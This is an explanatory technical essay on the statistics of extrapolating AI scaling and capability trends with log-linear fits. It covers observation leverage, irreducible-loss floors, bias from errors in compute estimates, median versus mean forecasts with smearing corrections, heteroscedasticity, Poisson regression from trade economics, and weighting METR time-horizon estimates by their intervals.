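A log fit gives every squared residual equal weight, but this does not give every observation equal influence on the forecast. The forecast is a weighted sum of the observed logarithms, and the weight of an observation is called its leverage. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard formula to ask how errors in small language models affect predictions about large ones:

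h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)·(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_i − ū)².

Here K is the number of observations, u_j is the horizontal position of observation j (a date or a log of compute), ū is the average position and u* is the position of the forecast. If observation j is too high by ε in logs, the forecast is too high by h_j·ε.

Lourie and colleagues work through four equally spaced observations and a forecast one step beyond the last. Applying the same formula three steps ahead gives larger weights:

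| | Oldest | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight one step ahead | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight three steps ahead | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The weights always add up to one, but individual weights grow in magnitude as the forecast moves further from the data. The oldest observation has a negative weight because raising it flattens the line, which lowers the forecast.

If four yearly observations lie exactly on the running example's trend, raising the latest by 0.5 increases the slope from 1.386 to 1.536 and today's fitted level by 0.35, so the crossing comes after 2.5 years instead of 3.0. Raising the oldest observation by 0.5 delays the crossing by about five months. A forecaster with time to re-measure only two models should choose the oldest and the latest.

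The same reasoning applies to errors that always go in one direction. Lourie and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, each with different hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training). The goal is to estimate the loss, a measure of prediction error, under the best possible settings. A limited search usually misses those settings, so the lowest loss it finds is too high.

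Trying too few settings overstates the loss most for small models. Only 7.9% of the settings tried on models with 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. Lourie and colleagues could not recover a usable scaling law with 4 or 16 settings per size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. The smallest models have negative weights in the forecast for a large model, so overstating their loss makes the forecast too low and a target loss appear closer than it is.

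### A loss that levels off

The formula for leverage assumes a straight line, and the loss of a language model does not follow one. Even a perfect model could not predict every next word of a text, so the loss approaches a floor above zero. A common law for it is

L = L∞ + A·C^(−k),

where L∞ is the floor, also called the irreducible loss, and C is compute. Subtracting the floor gives the excess loss, which is straight in logs:

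ln(L − L∞) = ln A − k·ln C.

If the forecaster does not subtract the floor L∞ from the losses before taking logarithms, the slope of ln L against ln C is −k·(L − L∞)/L. This slope approaches zero as the loss approaches the floor, so a straight line fitted to the uncorrected losses predicts too much improvement.

Suppose that the floor is 1.5, that k = 1/6 and that compute quadruples each year. The loss was 3.5 six years ago, is 2.0 today and has a target of 1.75. The excess loss has to halve, from 0.5 to 0.25. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the necessary increase in compute as a factor of 2^(1/k), which is 64 here and takes 3.0 years. In general,

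t* = ln[(L_0 − L∞)/(L_T − L∞)] / (k·g),

where L_0 is today's loss, L_T is the target and g is the yearly log growth of compute.

A forecaster who assumes a different floor will also estimate a different k from the same data. Fitting the curve through the losses of 3.5 and 2.0 each time gives:

| Assumed floor | Fitted k | Years until the loss reaches 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no floor) | 0.067 | 1.4 |
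| 1.4 | 0.151 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.167 | 3.0 |
| 1.6 | 0.187 | 3.8 |
| 1.7 | 0.215 | 6.0 |
| 1.75 or higher | – | never |

An error of 0.1 in the floor moves the date by five to nine months, and an error of 0.2 can double the wait. The effect is larger when the target is closer to the floor. The data may not help much in choosing the floor. Floors of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 imply losses of 2.52, 2.50 and 2.47 three years ago, halfway between the two observations, so telling them apart requires measuring the loss to within about 1%.

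Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to a separate sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. They conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the loss has begun to level off.

Their case study compares transformers, the standard design of language models, with normalisation layers placed either before each main block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). These layers rescale the numbers passing through the network. Pre-norm did better at the sizes tested. Post-norm appeared to overtake it at larger sizes when each design had its own fitted floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when the two shared a floor. The predicted crossing therefore depended on an assumption about the floors that the data could barely test.

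Training compute and time horizons don't have a floor of this kind, so their trends can be straight in logs without any subtraction.

### When compute itself is an estimate

Least squares assumes that all the error is in the vertical variable. This is harmless for a trend in time, because release dates are known almost exactly. But training compute is often estimated, and random errors in the estimates flatten the fitted slope of a law such as ln y = α + k·ln C. The models with the highest estimates tend to be ones whose compute was overestimated, so their y is lower than the estimates would suggest. The reverse happens with the lowest estimates.

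With independent errors, the expected slope in a large sample is k multiplied by

λ = s² / (s² + σ_m²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true ln C across the models and σ_m is that of the measurement errors. Five models released a year apart, with compute quadrupling each year, have an s of about 2. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores had errors that correspond to a σ_m of about 1. Then λ = 4/5, and a true exponent of 1 comes out at about 0.8.

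The crossing date moves by more than this suggests, because the line pivots about the middle of the data and so is also too low at today's level of compute. In the running example with k = 1, the flattened line would start 0.55 further from the threshold and climb by 1.11 a year instead of 1.386, so it would cross after 4.25 years instead of 3.0.

If σ_m is known, for instance from models with published compute, dividing the fitted slope by λ removes the bias. This correction is appropriate when the forecast assumes a path for true compute. Within the range of the data, the flatter, uncorrected line is better for predicting y from another rough estimate of compute.

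An error shared by all the estimates matters much less. D'Agostini shows that a constant offset in the horizontal variable shifts the line's level but not its slope. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor adds such an offset in logarithms.

Physicists who design fusion reactors have a similar problem when they fit power laws to data from existing machines, usually by ordinary least squares, and extend them to larger ones. Verdoolaege (2015) argues in *A New Robust Regression Method Based on Minimization of Geodesic Distances* that ordinary least squares ignores the often considerable uncertainty in the predictors, and proposes a method that models it explicitly.

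### Power-law trends and power-law distributions

*Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) contains a well-known warning against using log-log regression to fit power-law distributions. Such a distribution describes how often values of different sizes occur, with a probability density proportional to x^(−α). City populations may follow one. Fitting a power-law trend is a different use of the method, because a trend relates two variables, such as compute and loss.

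Researchers have often estimated α by drawing a histogram, taking logarithms of both axes and fitting a line. Clauset and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 simulated values with a true α of 2.5. Regression on the histogram gave estimates between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on the type of data and the width of the bars. Maximum likelihood gave 2.50 for continuous data and 2.49 for whole numbers.

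Most of the objections to fitting a line in logarithms depend on the vertical variable being a frequency. Random variation in a count is roughly normal before taking logs but not afterwards, so the usual standard errors are wrong. Neighbouring cumulative counts share most of their observations, so they are strongly correlated. The probabilities given by the fitted line also may not add up to one. These problems don't arise in a trend where each point is a separate measurement with error proportional to its value.

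Clauset and colleagues' objection to R² does apply here. R² is the share of the variance that the line accounts for, and they point out that it is often high even for data that do not follow a power law. In an example from *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* on links between blogs, the distribution was visibly curved on a log-log plot and a lognormal fitted it far better than a power law did, yet the regression line had an R² of 0.898.

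In a growth trend, R² is high mainly because the quantity has grown so much. The five observations at the start of this section have an R² of 0.97. Now take a series with no noise, whose logarithm rises by 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8 in successive years. A straight line fitted to its five points also has an R² of 0.97. The line's slope is 1.4, so it would reach 64 times its current level in 3.0 years. But if the slowdown continues, the series' logarithm will rise by 0.4 next year and then stop rising. The problem is easy to see in the residuals, which are −0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4. For the same reason, the flattening at the top of Whitfill and colleagues' data deserves more attention than the 91% of variance that their line explains.

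## Median and mean predictions

The fitted curve gives the median of a quantity at each date, and the mean trend lies above it. In the running example, the two cross the threshold about a month apart. The gap can exceed a year when the data are noisy, the trend is slow or there are few observations. In such cases, the mean of a falling quantity may never reach a threshold that the median reaches within six years.

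### The fitted curve gives the median

Let m = a + b·t be the height of the line at some date, so that y = exp(m)·exp(e). Because the exponential function always increases, y is below exp(m) exactly when the error is below zero:

P(y < exp(m)) = P(e < 0).

If the error is as likely to be negative as positive, y is equally likely to fall above or below exp(m), so exp(m) is the median of y. The same argument applies to any percentile and does not require normal errors. However, least squares makes the residuals average zero, so the fitted line passes through the median only if the errors are roughly symmetric.

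Means do not convert in this way. By Jensen's inequality, the average of exp(e) is greater than the exponential of the average of e whenever e varies. The mean of y is therefore above exp(m) for any errors that average zero. For normal errors with constant spread σ, the size of the gap comes from the integral

E[exp(e)] = ∫ exp(e) · exp(−e²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) de.

Completing the square in the exponent gives

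e − e²/(2σ²) = σ²/2 − (e − σ²)²/(2σ²).

The constant σ²/2 comes outside the integral as the factor exp(σ²/2). What remains inside is the density of a normal variable with mean σ² and standard deviation σ, which integrates to one. Therefore

E[y] = exp(m)·exp(σ²/2).

The mean is 13% above the median at σ = 0.5, 65% above it at σ = 1, and about three times the median at σ = 1.5.

*Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (More, 2022) describes this gap in Amazon's demand forecasts for devices such as tablets and e-readers. Several kinds of models trained on the logarithm of sales persistently forecast too few sales. Their residuals averaged close to zero in logs, but the average was large and positive after conversion to units sold.

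To predict the mean of the true values, the forecaster should include only real differences between models in σ. In the running example, with real differences of 0.4 and measurement errors of 0.3, the true mean is 8% above the median instead of 13%. The correction matters more for Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores. The errors in these estimates have a standard deviation of about 1, and including them in σ would raise the predicted mean by a further 65%.

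When a forecaster converts a compute forecast through a power law, the result also depends on whether the median or the mean of compute goes in. Suppose that y = A·C^k exactly, with k = 0.5, and that ln C is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Putting the median of C into the formula gives the median of y. Putting in the mean of C gives a value 28% above the median of y, whereas the mean of y is only 13% above it, because the standard deviation of ln y is half that of ln C.

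### The shift in the crossing date

The mean trend reaches the threshold when a + b·t + σ²/2 = ln T, so its crossing date is

t_mean = t* − σ²/(2b).

For a rising quantity, this is earlier than the median trend's crossing date t* by the following amounts:

| Residual spread σ | Doubling time of 6 months | Doubling time of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 days | 132 days |
| 1.0 | 132 days | 1.4 years |
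| 1.5 | 296 days | 3.2 years |

The shift is about 0.72·σ² doubling times, regardless of how far away the threshold is. Doubling σ quadruples the shift, so a poor estimate of σ matters much more when the data are noisy.

Kwa and colleagues' log fit gives the date when the median trend crosses the threshold. With their doubling time of 207 days and an assumed σ of 0.5, the mean trend would cross 37 days earlier. This difference is small compared with the gap of about two years between the date predicted from METR's full series and the date predicted from recent models alone.

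When the mean trend crosses the threshold, most new models are still below it, because a few models far above it raise the mean. The threshold is then σ²/2 above the median in logs, or σ/2 standard deviations, so the share of new models above it is 40% for σ = 0.5 and 31% for σ = 1.

### Costs and losses

For a quantity that falls, b is negative, and the same formula puts the mean's crossing after the median's, because the mean is still above the median and has further to fall. If costs fall at a log rate of c a year, the mean reaches the threshold σ²/(2c) years after the median does. At the 0.121 a year that Lafond and colleagues found for solar modules, a spread of σ = 0.5 would delay the mean's crossing by just over a year.

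For a loss that levels off, the correction applies only to the excess loss, the part above the floor. In the earlier example with a floor of 1.5, the excess loss fell at a log rate of 0.231 a year, and the median reached the target of 1.75 after 3.0 years. If the excess loss has a spread of 0.3, the mean reaches the target 71 days later.

### Duan's smearing estimator

The factor exp(σ²/2) is exact only for normal errors. *Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes* (2026) points out that outliers inflate the estimate of σ², and the formula then scales up every prediction. Duan (1983) proposed the smearing estimator, which replaces this factor with the average of the exponentiated residuals:

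D = (1/n)·Σ exp(e_i), and the predicted mean is exp(m)·D.

The calculation treats each past residual as an equally likely future error, works out what y would be with each one, and takes the average. An exponentiated residual is simply the observed value divided by the fitted value, so the five observations behind the running example give:

| Years from today | Observed value | Fitted value | Observed ÷ fitted |
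|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| −3 | 4.9 | 4 | 1.23 |
| −2 | 13 | 16 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 117 | 64 | 1.83 |
| 0 | 172 | 256 | 0.67 |

The ratios average 1.07, so the predicted mean is 7% above the fitted curve and crosses the threshold 18 days earlier than the median. The normal formula, with the estimated spread of 0.46, gives a factor of 1.11 and a crossing 28 days earlier than the median's.

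Most of this difference comes from a correction that Duan's average lacks, not from the shape of the errors. Least squares places the line as close as it can to the observations, so the residuals tend to be smaller than the true errors. The estimate of 0.46 corrects for this by dividing the sum of squares by three instead of five. If the normal formula divided by five, it would give 1.07.

One remedy is to calculate the factor from data not used in the fit. *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data* (2026) does this with neural networks that predict the logarithm of insurance claims. It calculates Duan's factor from the residuals on a separate validation set, then uses it to convert median predictions into means in dollars. A forecaster with five observations can't easily set any aside. One observation can also have a large effect on the result in such a small sample. The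 value of 117, for example, makes up about a third of the total above. If large errors are rare, five residuals will probably include none.

Duan described the smearing estimator as a way to guard against a wrong assumption about the errors while giving up little precision. Giles (2014) explains that if the errors are normal, the estimator is less precise than the normal formula, but the loss is very small when σ² is at most 1.

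Giles also tried both corrections, and no correction, on several data sets. For women's wages, the uncorrected forecast had the lowest root mean squared error, at 1.53, followed by Duan's method at 1.60 and the normal formula at 1.82. For library subscriptions to economics journals, Duan's method had the lowest error, at 200, compared with 545 for no correction and 874 for the normal formula, even though a test had found no evidence against normal errors. Each comparison used only eight to ten forecasts, so the results show that the choice of method can matter, but not which method is generally best.

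Both corrections also apply a single factor along the whole trend. This is wrong if the spread around the trend changes, and *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) notes that using a single factor can leave a persistent error. At Amazon, More found that a single factor removed at most half of the bias, because high sales forecasts needed a larger correction than low ones.

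### Uncertainty about the fitted line

The formulas so far treat the slope and level of the line as known. If the forecaster has estimated them from n observations, the variance of ln y around the prediction at date t is

V(t) = σ²·[1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S], where S = Σ(t_i − t̄)².

The 1 in the brackets accounts for the error of the new observation, 1/n for the uncertainty in the line's level at the average date t̄, and the last term for the uncertainty in the slope. An error of 0.1 in the yearly slope moves the prediction by 0.1 for each year of distance from t̄, so the slope's contribution to the variance grows with the square of that distance.

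With this uncertainty included, the mean is exp(m + V/2). For the five yearly observations, n = 5, t̄ = −2 and S = 10. Taking σ as 0.5 gives:

| Years from today | V | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 12.4 | about 490 |

If the line were known, the ratio would be 1.13 at every date. The mean now crosses the threshold after 2.69 years, which is 112 days before the median instead of 33 days.

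If a quantity is falling, its predicted mean eventually starts to rise, because the median falls by a constant log amount each year while the correction grows with the square of the distance. Suppose a cost has fallen at a log rate of 0.121 a year over five yearly observations, with σ = 0.3. The median cost halves in 5.7 years. The mean falls to about 60% of today's fitted cost after 11 years and then increases, so it never reaches half.

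Five observations leave the slope very uncertain. Its standard error is 0.3/√10 = 0.095, which leaves about a 10% chance that the true trend is upward. If it is, the cost grows exponentially, and this possibility eventually outweighs everything else in the mean. The mean is correct given those assumptions, but it mostly describes a future the forecaster thinks unlikely.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast the median costs of technologies. One reason is that in their model, where shocks accumulate, parameter uncertainty makes the expected cost diverge as the forecast distance grows. They add that the median is simpler and more robust because calculating it does not require an estimate of the variance.

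Having to estimate the variance can make the mean a worse forecast by squared error, even though in theory the mean has the smallest expected squared error. Bårdsen and Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Levels of log Variables in Vector Autoregressions*, derived the mean correction for systems of several economic series and tested it in 10,000 simulations, estimating all parameters from 100 observations. For series in which shocks accumulate, the plain exponential of the log forecast generally had the smaller root mean squared error, and its advantage grew with the forecast distance and the size of the errors. The corrected forecast did slightly better only at short distances. Data on US investment and national output from 1947 to 1988 gave similar results.

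An earlier study of the same American data reported large gains from the correction. Bårdsen and Lütkepohl attribute those gains to that study's scoring method, which averaged errors over forecasts of different lengths, all made from a single starting date. Their own results concern series in which shocks accumulate and variances must be estimated over many steps. For a forecast close to the data with stable, independent errors, the correction is small and should do less harm.

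### When the mean is infinite

The table above is for a known σ. When the forecaster has to estimate σ, ln y follows a Student-t distribution instead of a normal one, here with three degrees of freedom (the divisor used to estimate the residual spread). Its heavier tails allow for the possibility that the true σ is much larger than the estimate.

In a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the density at a large distance z from the centre falls roughly as z^(−(ν+1)), while the level y grows exponentially with z. Their product keeps growing as z increases, so the integral for the mean has no finite value. In the running example three years ahead, the scale of the distribution is 0.46·√3.7 = 0.89, and going from z = 10 to z = 20 makes the density about 15 times smaller but y about 7,500 times larger.

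More observations do not make the mean finite, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power. With a hundred observations, the part of the tail that makes the mean infinite is much further out, but it is still there. The median is still exp(m), with the same crossing date as before.

Forecasters who need a finite mean can truncate the distribution, a practice that *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) describes for forecasts of customer spending. The mean may then depend mainly on the cut-off. In the five-point example, when forecasting three years ahead, excluding values above 1,000 times the median gives a mean of 3.7 times the median. Raising the cut-off to a million times the median increases the mean to about 95 times the median. The cut-off therefore needs a good justification. For training compute, the forecaster might use the largest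 run that the supply of chips could support.

### The mean level and the mean date

Averaging the level and averaging the date give different answers, and they move in opposite directions. Suppose that the forecaster knows today's level but has three equally likely doubling times. The threshold is still 64 times today's level, or six doublings away. The last column shows the level in each case after 2.43 years:

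| Doubling time | Crossing date (years from today) | Multiple of today's level after 2.43 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 157.4 |
| 6 months | 3.0 | 29.2 |
| 12 months | 6.0 | 5.4 |

The mean level reaches the threshold of 64 after 2.43 years. The median crossing time is 3.0 years and the mean crossing time is 3.7 years. A team running simulations could report any of these three figures, depending on whether it averaged the levels, took the median crossing time or averaged the crossing times.

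The fastest case supplies 82% of the total in the last column, so it largely determines when the mean level crosses the threshold. The slowest case accounts for more than half of the total waiting time, so it has the largest effect on the mean crossing date. If b is the slope and D is the log distance to the threshold, the level exp(b·t) and the waiting time D/b are both convex functions of b. Uncertainty about b therefore raises both averages, which makes the mean level cross earlier and the mean crossing date later. If the slope might be close to zero, the mean crossing date may not exist.

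### Which number a decision needs

Someone planning for a total needs the mean prediction, not the median. Suppose a grid operator expects 40 training runs next year, the median run needs 10 megawatts, and σ = 1. Multiplying the median by 40 gives 400 megawatts, but the expected total is 660 because a few very large runs use much of the power. R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) gives the general rule that means, unlike medians, can be added up.

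The expected total is 660 megawatts whether or not the runs' errors are independent. If the errors are independent, the actual total would usually be within about 140 megawatts of 660. If all the runs shared one error, the total would have an even chance of being below 400 megawatts, and the operator would need the whole distribution to decide how much capacity to build.

If a threshold is "as likely as not" to be crossed by some date, that date is the median crossing date, which is 3.0 years away in the example with three doubling times. The mean date is appropriate when a cost accumulates until the crossing. If a monitoring office costs €1 million a year and will close once a model crosses the threshold, its expected cost is €3.7 million, not the €3.0 million that the median would give.

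A regulator preparing rules may need a percentile other than the median, or a date other than the mean, depending on the ratio of the harm from each day of being late to the harm from each day of being ready too early. If that ratio is nine to one, expected harm is lowest when the rules are ready on the date by which there is a 10% chance that the threshold has been crossed.

Anyone scoring forecasts also has to know which quantity the forecaster meant to report. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and always gave the correct mean. Another always gave 0.05 and had a slightly lower average absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97. When the first forecaster gave the median instead, the error fell to 0.86. The mean minimises expected squared error and the median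 minimises expected absolute error, so Gneiting argues that forecasters should know the scoring rule in advance or be told which quantity to report.

For a lognormal quantity, the best forecast under absolute percentage error is exp(−σ²) times the median, by Gneiting's formula. This is below the median, by 22% in the running example, because an error counts for more when the actual value is small. A forecaster trying to minimise percentage errors would therefore report a curve that crosses the threshold 66 days after the median trend and 99 days after the mean trend.

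## When the size of the errors is not constant

So far we have assumed that the residual spread σ is the same at every date and for every model. Errors are heteroscedastic when their spread changes along the trend or from one observation to another. Heteroscedasticity moves the dates of the first crossing and the mean crossing but not the median crossing, and it can make the forecaster's standard errors too small or too large.

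### The fitted line and its standard error

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the observed logarithms, so its error is the same weighted sum of the individual errors:

b̂ − b = Σ(t_i − t̄)·e_i / S, where S = Σ(t_i − t̄)².

If each e_i averages zero, the sum also averages zero, whatever the individual spreads. The same holds for the level. Least squares is therefore unbiased for the log trend, provided the trend is straight in logs.

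What suffers is precision. A noisy observation counts as much as a reliable one, and the usual standard error of the slope, σ/√S, assumes a single σ. If observation i has spread σ_i, the true variance of the slope is

Σ(t_i − t̄)²·σ_i² / S².

The usual formula understates the uncertainty when the noisiest observations are at both ends of the data, and overstates it when they are in the middle.

When the spread of the errors rises steadily, the usual formula can give the right standard error for the slope but understate the forecast's. Suppose the error variance of five yearly observations rises in equal steps from 0.05 to 0.45, averaging 0.25. The usual standard error of the slope, 0.158, is still right on average, because the large variance at one end offsets the small variance at the other. But a forecast depends most on the latest observation, which is now the noisiest. Three years ahead,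 the line has a standard error of 0.94 in logs, while the usual formula gives 0.82. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its variance would reduce the actual standard error to 0.84.

The residual spread from an ordinary regression describes the period the data cover, but a forecaster needs the spread of new models at the date of the crossing. If the variance keeps rising by 0.1 a year, it will be 0.75 three years from now, three times the average in the data.

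### Robust standard errors and tests

Robust standard errors, which econometricians name after Eicker and White, put each squared residual in place of the unknown σ_i²:

standard error of b̂ = √[Σ(t_i − t̄)²·ê_i²] / S.

In a large sample, robust standard errors work without any assumption about how the spread changes. In a small one they can be badly wrong, because the fitted line tilts towards the first and last observations and makes their residuals too small. For the five observations in the running example, the robust standard error is 0.11, compared with 0.15 from the usual formula. A common correction, which divides each residual by one minus its leverage, gives 0.24. Five observations are evidently too few to show which figure is right. Even in a large sample, robust standard errors don't change the fitted line or forecast the future spread.

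The simplest test for a changing spread is the Breusch–Pagan test. The forecaster regresses the squared residuals on the date, multiplies the R² of that regression by the number of observations, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In the five-point example, the squared residuals rise by 0.056 a year and the test statistic is 1.98 (P ≈ 0.16), which is not clear evidence of a change. Yet if that rise continued, the variance three years from now would be about three times its value in the middle of the data.

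### The mean trend gets a different slope

With a constant spread, the mean trend is parallel to the median trend and slightly above it. Now let the errors be normal with a log variance of v + c·t. The mean is then

E[y] = exp(a + b·t)·exp((v + c·t)/2) = exp(a + v/2)·exp((b + c/2)·t).

The mean still grows exponentially, but at the rate b + c/2 instead of b. For a power law in compute with log variance v + c·ln C, the same algebra gives the mean an exponent of k + c/2.

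In the running example, suppose that the variance on the log scale is 0.25 + 0.25t, so that σ rises from 0.5 today to 1.0 in three years. The log of the mean then grows by 1.386 + 0.125 = 1.511 a year, so the mean doubles every 5.5 months. The log of the mean starts 0.125 above the log of the median, so the mean crosses the threshold after (4.159 − 0.125)/1.511 = 2.67 years. If σ stayed at 0.5, the mean would cross after 2.91 years.

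The date when a share q of new models exceeds the threshold now has to satisfy

ln T = a + b·t + z_q·σ(t),

which a forecaster can solve by trial and error. The table also includes a shrinking spread, with a log variance of 1.00 − 0.25t, so that σ falls from 1.0 today to 0.5 in three years. The second row assumes one release a month with independent errors.

| Event (years from today) | σ stays at 0.5 | σ rises from 0.5 to 1.0 | σ falls from 1.0 to 0.5 |
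|---|---|---|---|
| A new model has a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold | 2.54 | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| The chance that some model has exceeded it passes 50% | 2.75 | 2.42 | 2.58 |
| The mean trend reaches it | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.90 |
| The median trend reaches it | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| A new model has a 90% chance of exceeding it | 3.46 | 4.04 | 3.37 |

The rising spread widens the gap between the 10% and 90% dates from 0.92 to 1.86 years. Most of the extra time falls after the median crossing because the spread keeps increasing. The likely date of the first crossing moves four months earlier.

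The falling spread gives dates close to those for a constant 0.5, even though today's spread is twice as large. A forecaster who measured today's spread of 1.0 and assumed it would stay constant would get 10% and 90% dates of 2.08 and 3.92 years and a mean crossing at 2.64 years, all too far from the median crossing.

A variance can't follow a sloped straight line for long, because the line falls below zero in one direction. The rising variance would have been zero a year ago, and the falling one would reach zero in four years. Modelling the logarithm of the spread avoids negative values. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses this approach in a reanalysis of METR's data, where the spread of task difficulty varies with task length.

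### The gravity equation

Economists have argued about the slope of the mean for two decades, mostly using trade data. Their gravity equation predicts trade between two countries from the sizes of their economies and the distance between them, each raised to a power. Economists usually estimated these powers by taking logarithms and running a least-squares regression. In *Gravity-Defying Trade* (2003), published in 2006 as *The log of gravity*, Santos Silva and Tenreyro argued that this method can give the wrong powers.

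They read the equation as a claim about expected trade:

y = exp(x·β)·η, with E[η] = 1.

Here x holds the logarithms of the predictors, β holds their elasticities (the powers), and η is a multiplicative error. Taking logarithms gives ln y = x·β + ln η. The average of η is one for every pair of countries, but the average of ln η depends on how much η varies. If η is lognormal with variance s², then

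E[ln η] = −½·ln(1 + s²).

When s² changes with x, this term changes too, and the regression's estimate of β includes that change. The formula b + c/2 describes the same problem. Log regression estimates the slope of the median trend, so using it as the slope of the mean gives an error of c/2.

A constant s² would require the variance of trade to be proportional to the square of its mean. Santos Silva and Tenreyro see no reason to expect that. Trade can't be negative, so its variance has to approach zero as expected trade does, but it could do so at many rates.

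Their remedy borrows the estimator for Poisson regression, a method for counts, and chooses β so that

Σ[y_i − exp(x_i·β)]·x_i = 0.

The method is called Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood because the data don't have to follow a Poisson distribution, or even be whole numbers. The estimate approaches the true β in large samples as long as exp(x·β) is the correct mean. Nonlinear least squares multiplies each term by an additional factor of exp(x_i·β), so the largest observations dominate that fit. The standard errors should be robust, since the true variance is unlikely to match the Poisson assumption.

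### Their simulations and trade results

To compare the three methods, Santos Silva and Tenreyro simulated 10,000 data sets of 1,000 observations each. The mean of y was μ = exp(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ was a standard normal variable and x₂ was one with probability 0.4 and zero otherwise. Both coefficients were therefore exactly 1. The errors were lognormal, with four different patterns of variance. The average errors in the coefficient on x₁ were:

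| Variance of y | Log regression | Nonlinear least squares | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ² (constant relative spread) | 0.00 | +0.27 | 0.00 |
| μ (relative spread shrinks as μ rises) | +0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| μ + exp(x₂)·μ² | +0.13 | +0.33 | −0.01 |
| μ³ (relative spread grows with μ) | −0.29 | +1.66 | −0.04 |

The signs agree with the formula for E[ln η]. Log regression overestimates how fast the mean grows if the relative spread shrinks as μ rises, and underestimates it if the relative spread grows. Suppose compute quadruples every year and the mean of y must rise 64-fold. This takes 3.0 years with the true exponent of 1, but an exponent of 1.21 gives 2.5 years and 0.71 gives 4.2.

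These are errors only for someone forecasting the mean. In the last row of the table, the median of y is μ/√(1 + μ), which is nearly proportional to μ when μ is small and to √μ when μ is large. No single power describes this median, and 0.71 is a kind of average of the changing power. A changing spread can therefore also break the assumption that made log regression unbiased, because when the mean trend is straight in logs, the median trend is straight only if the log variance is linear in log μ.

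A second set of simulations rounded y to whole numbers, which created many zeros. A zero has no logarithm, so the log regression left the zeros out, as is usual. Its exponent was too low by 0.24 to 0.50 in all four cases, while the Poisson exponent was never off by more than 0.03. A forecaster who drops early AI models because they scored zero on a benchmark runs a similar risk.

The real data covered 137 countries in 1990, or 18,632 directed pairs, and only 52% of the pairs traded at all. Switching from the log regression to Poisson regression changed the estimated elasticity for the exporter's national income from 0.94 to 0.73, and for distance from −1.17 to −0.79. The estimated effect of a free-trade agreement fell from 117% more trade to 30% more. Leaving out the pairs with no trade hardly changed the Poisson estimates, so those pairs can't explain the difference. A general test for misspecification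 rejected the log regression but not the Poisson one. This supports using Poisson regression to estimate expected trade in this data set, though it doesn't show how large the difference would be elsewhere.

### Objections, and a poor fit for AI trends

Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2021) answer objections to the method in *The Log of Gravity at 15*. Some economists preferred more flexible models for counts, such as the negative binomial, because real data vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Santos Silva and Tenreyro reply that those models help predict the probability of each count, but a gravity equation needs only the mean. The estimates from such models also depend on the units of y, so measuring compute in single operations would give a different slope from measuring it in units of 10^24 operations.

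Another objection was that the estimates become unreliable when every exporter and every importer has its own parameter. Later proofs showed that the Poisson estimates stay consistent in this case, but the usual standard errors do not and need a correction. An AI trend with one slope and one level doesn't have this problem.

They also concede that the error from log regression is small in many applications, which they think explains why the method is still popular. They note that for positive data, log regression consistently estimates the trend of the geometric mean, which equals the median when the errors are lognormal. They prefer the ordinary mean because trade data contain so many zeros. Their criticism doesn't apply to a forecast of the median crossing from all-positive data.

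The Poisson method may be a poor choice for a fast-growing AI measure, even when the goal is to estimate the mean. With the running example's five observations, it gives a doubling time of 8 months and a crossing after 4.3 years. Doubling the latest observation shortens the time to crossing to 2.8 years. When errors are proportional to the measure's size, a given percentage error counts four times as much in the Poisson equation as the same percentage error a year earlier, so the last two observations nearly determine the fit.

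One argument for Poisson regression in trade was that large countries have better data, so giving small countries more weight would amplify measurement error. In METR's data the largest values are the worst measured, so giving them more weight would amplify the error instead. A gamma pseudo-likelihood, which also needs only the correct mean, divides each term by exp(x_i·β), so equal percentage errors count equally. Fitted to the five observations, it gives a mean crossing at 2.8 years, or 2.4 if the latest value were twice as high.

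### Weights from METR's intervals

When the forecaster knows how precise each observation is, weighted least squares can use that information. It chooses a and b to minimise

Σ w_i·(ln y_i − a − b·t_i)², with w_i = 1/σ_i².

METR publishes a 95% interval for each model's time horizon. A 95% interval of a normal distribution is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the spread in natural logs is roughly

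s_i = ln(upper/lower) / 3.92.

METR's January 2026 estimates have intervals of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 (s = 0.37) and 74 to 201 minutes for o3 (s = 0.25). The interval for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives s = 0.48. The newsletter Understanding AI reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (s = 0.66) and quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

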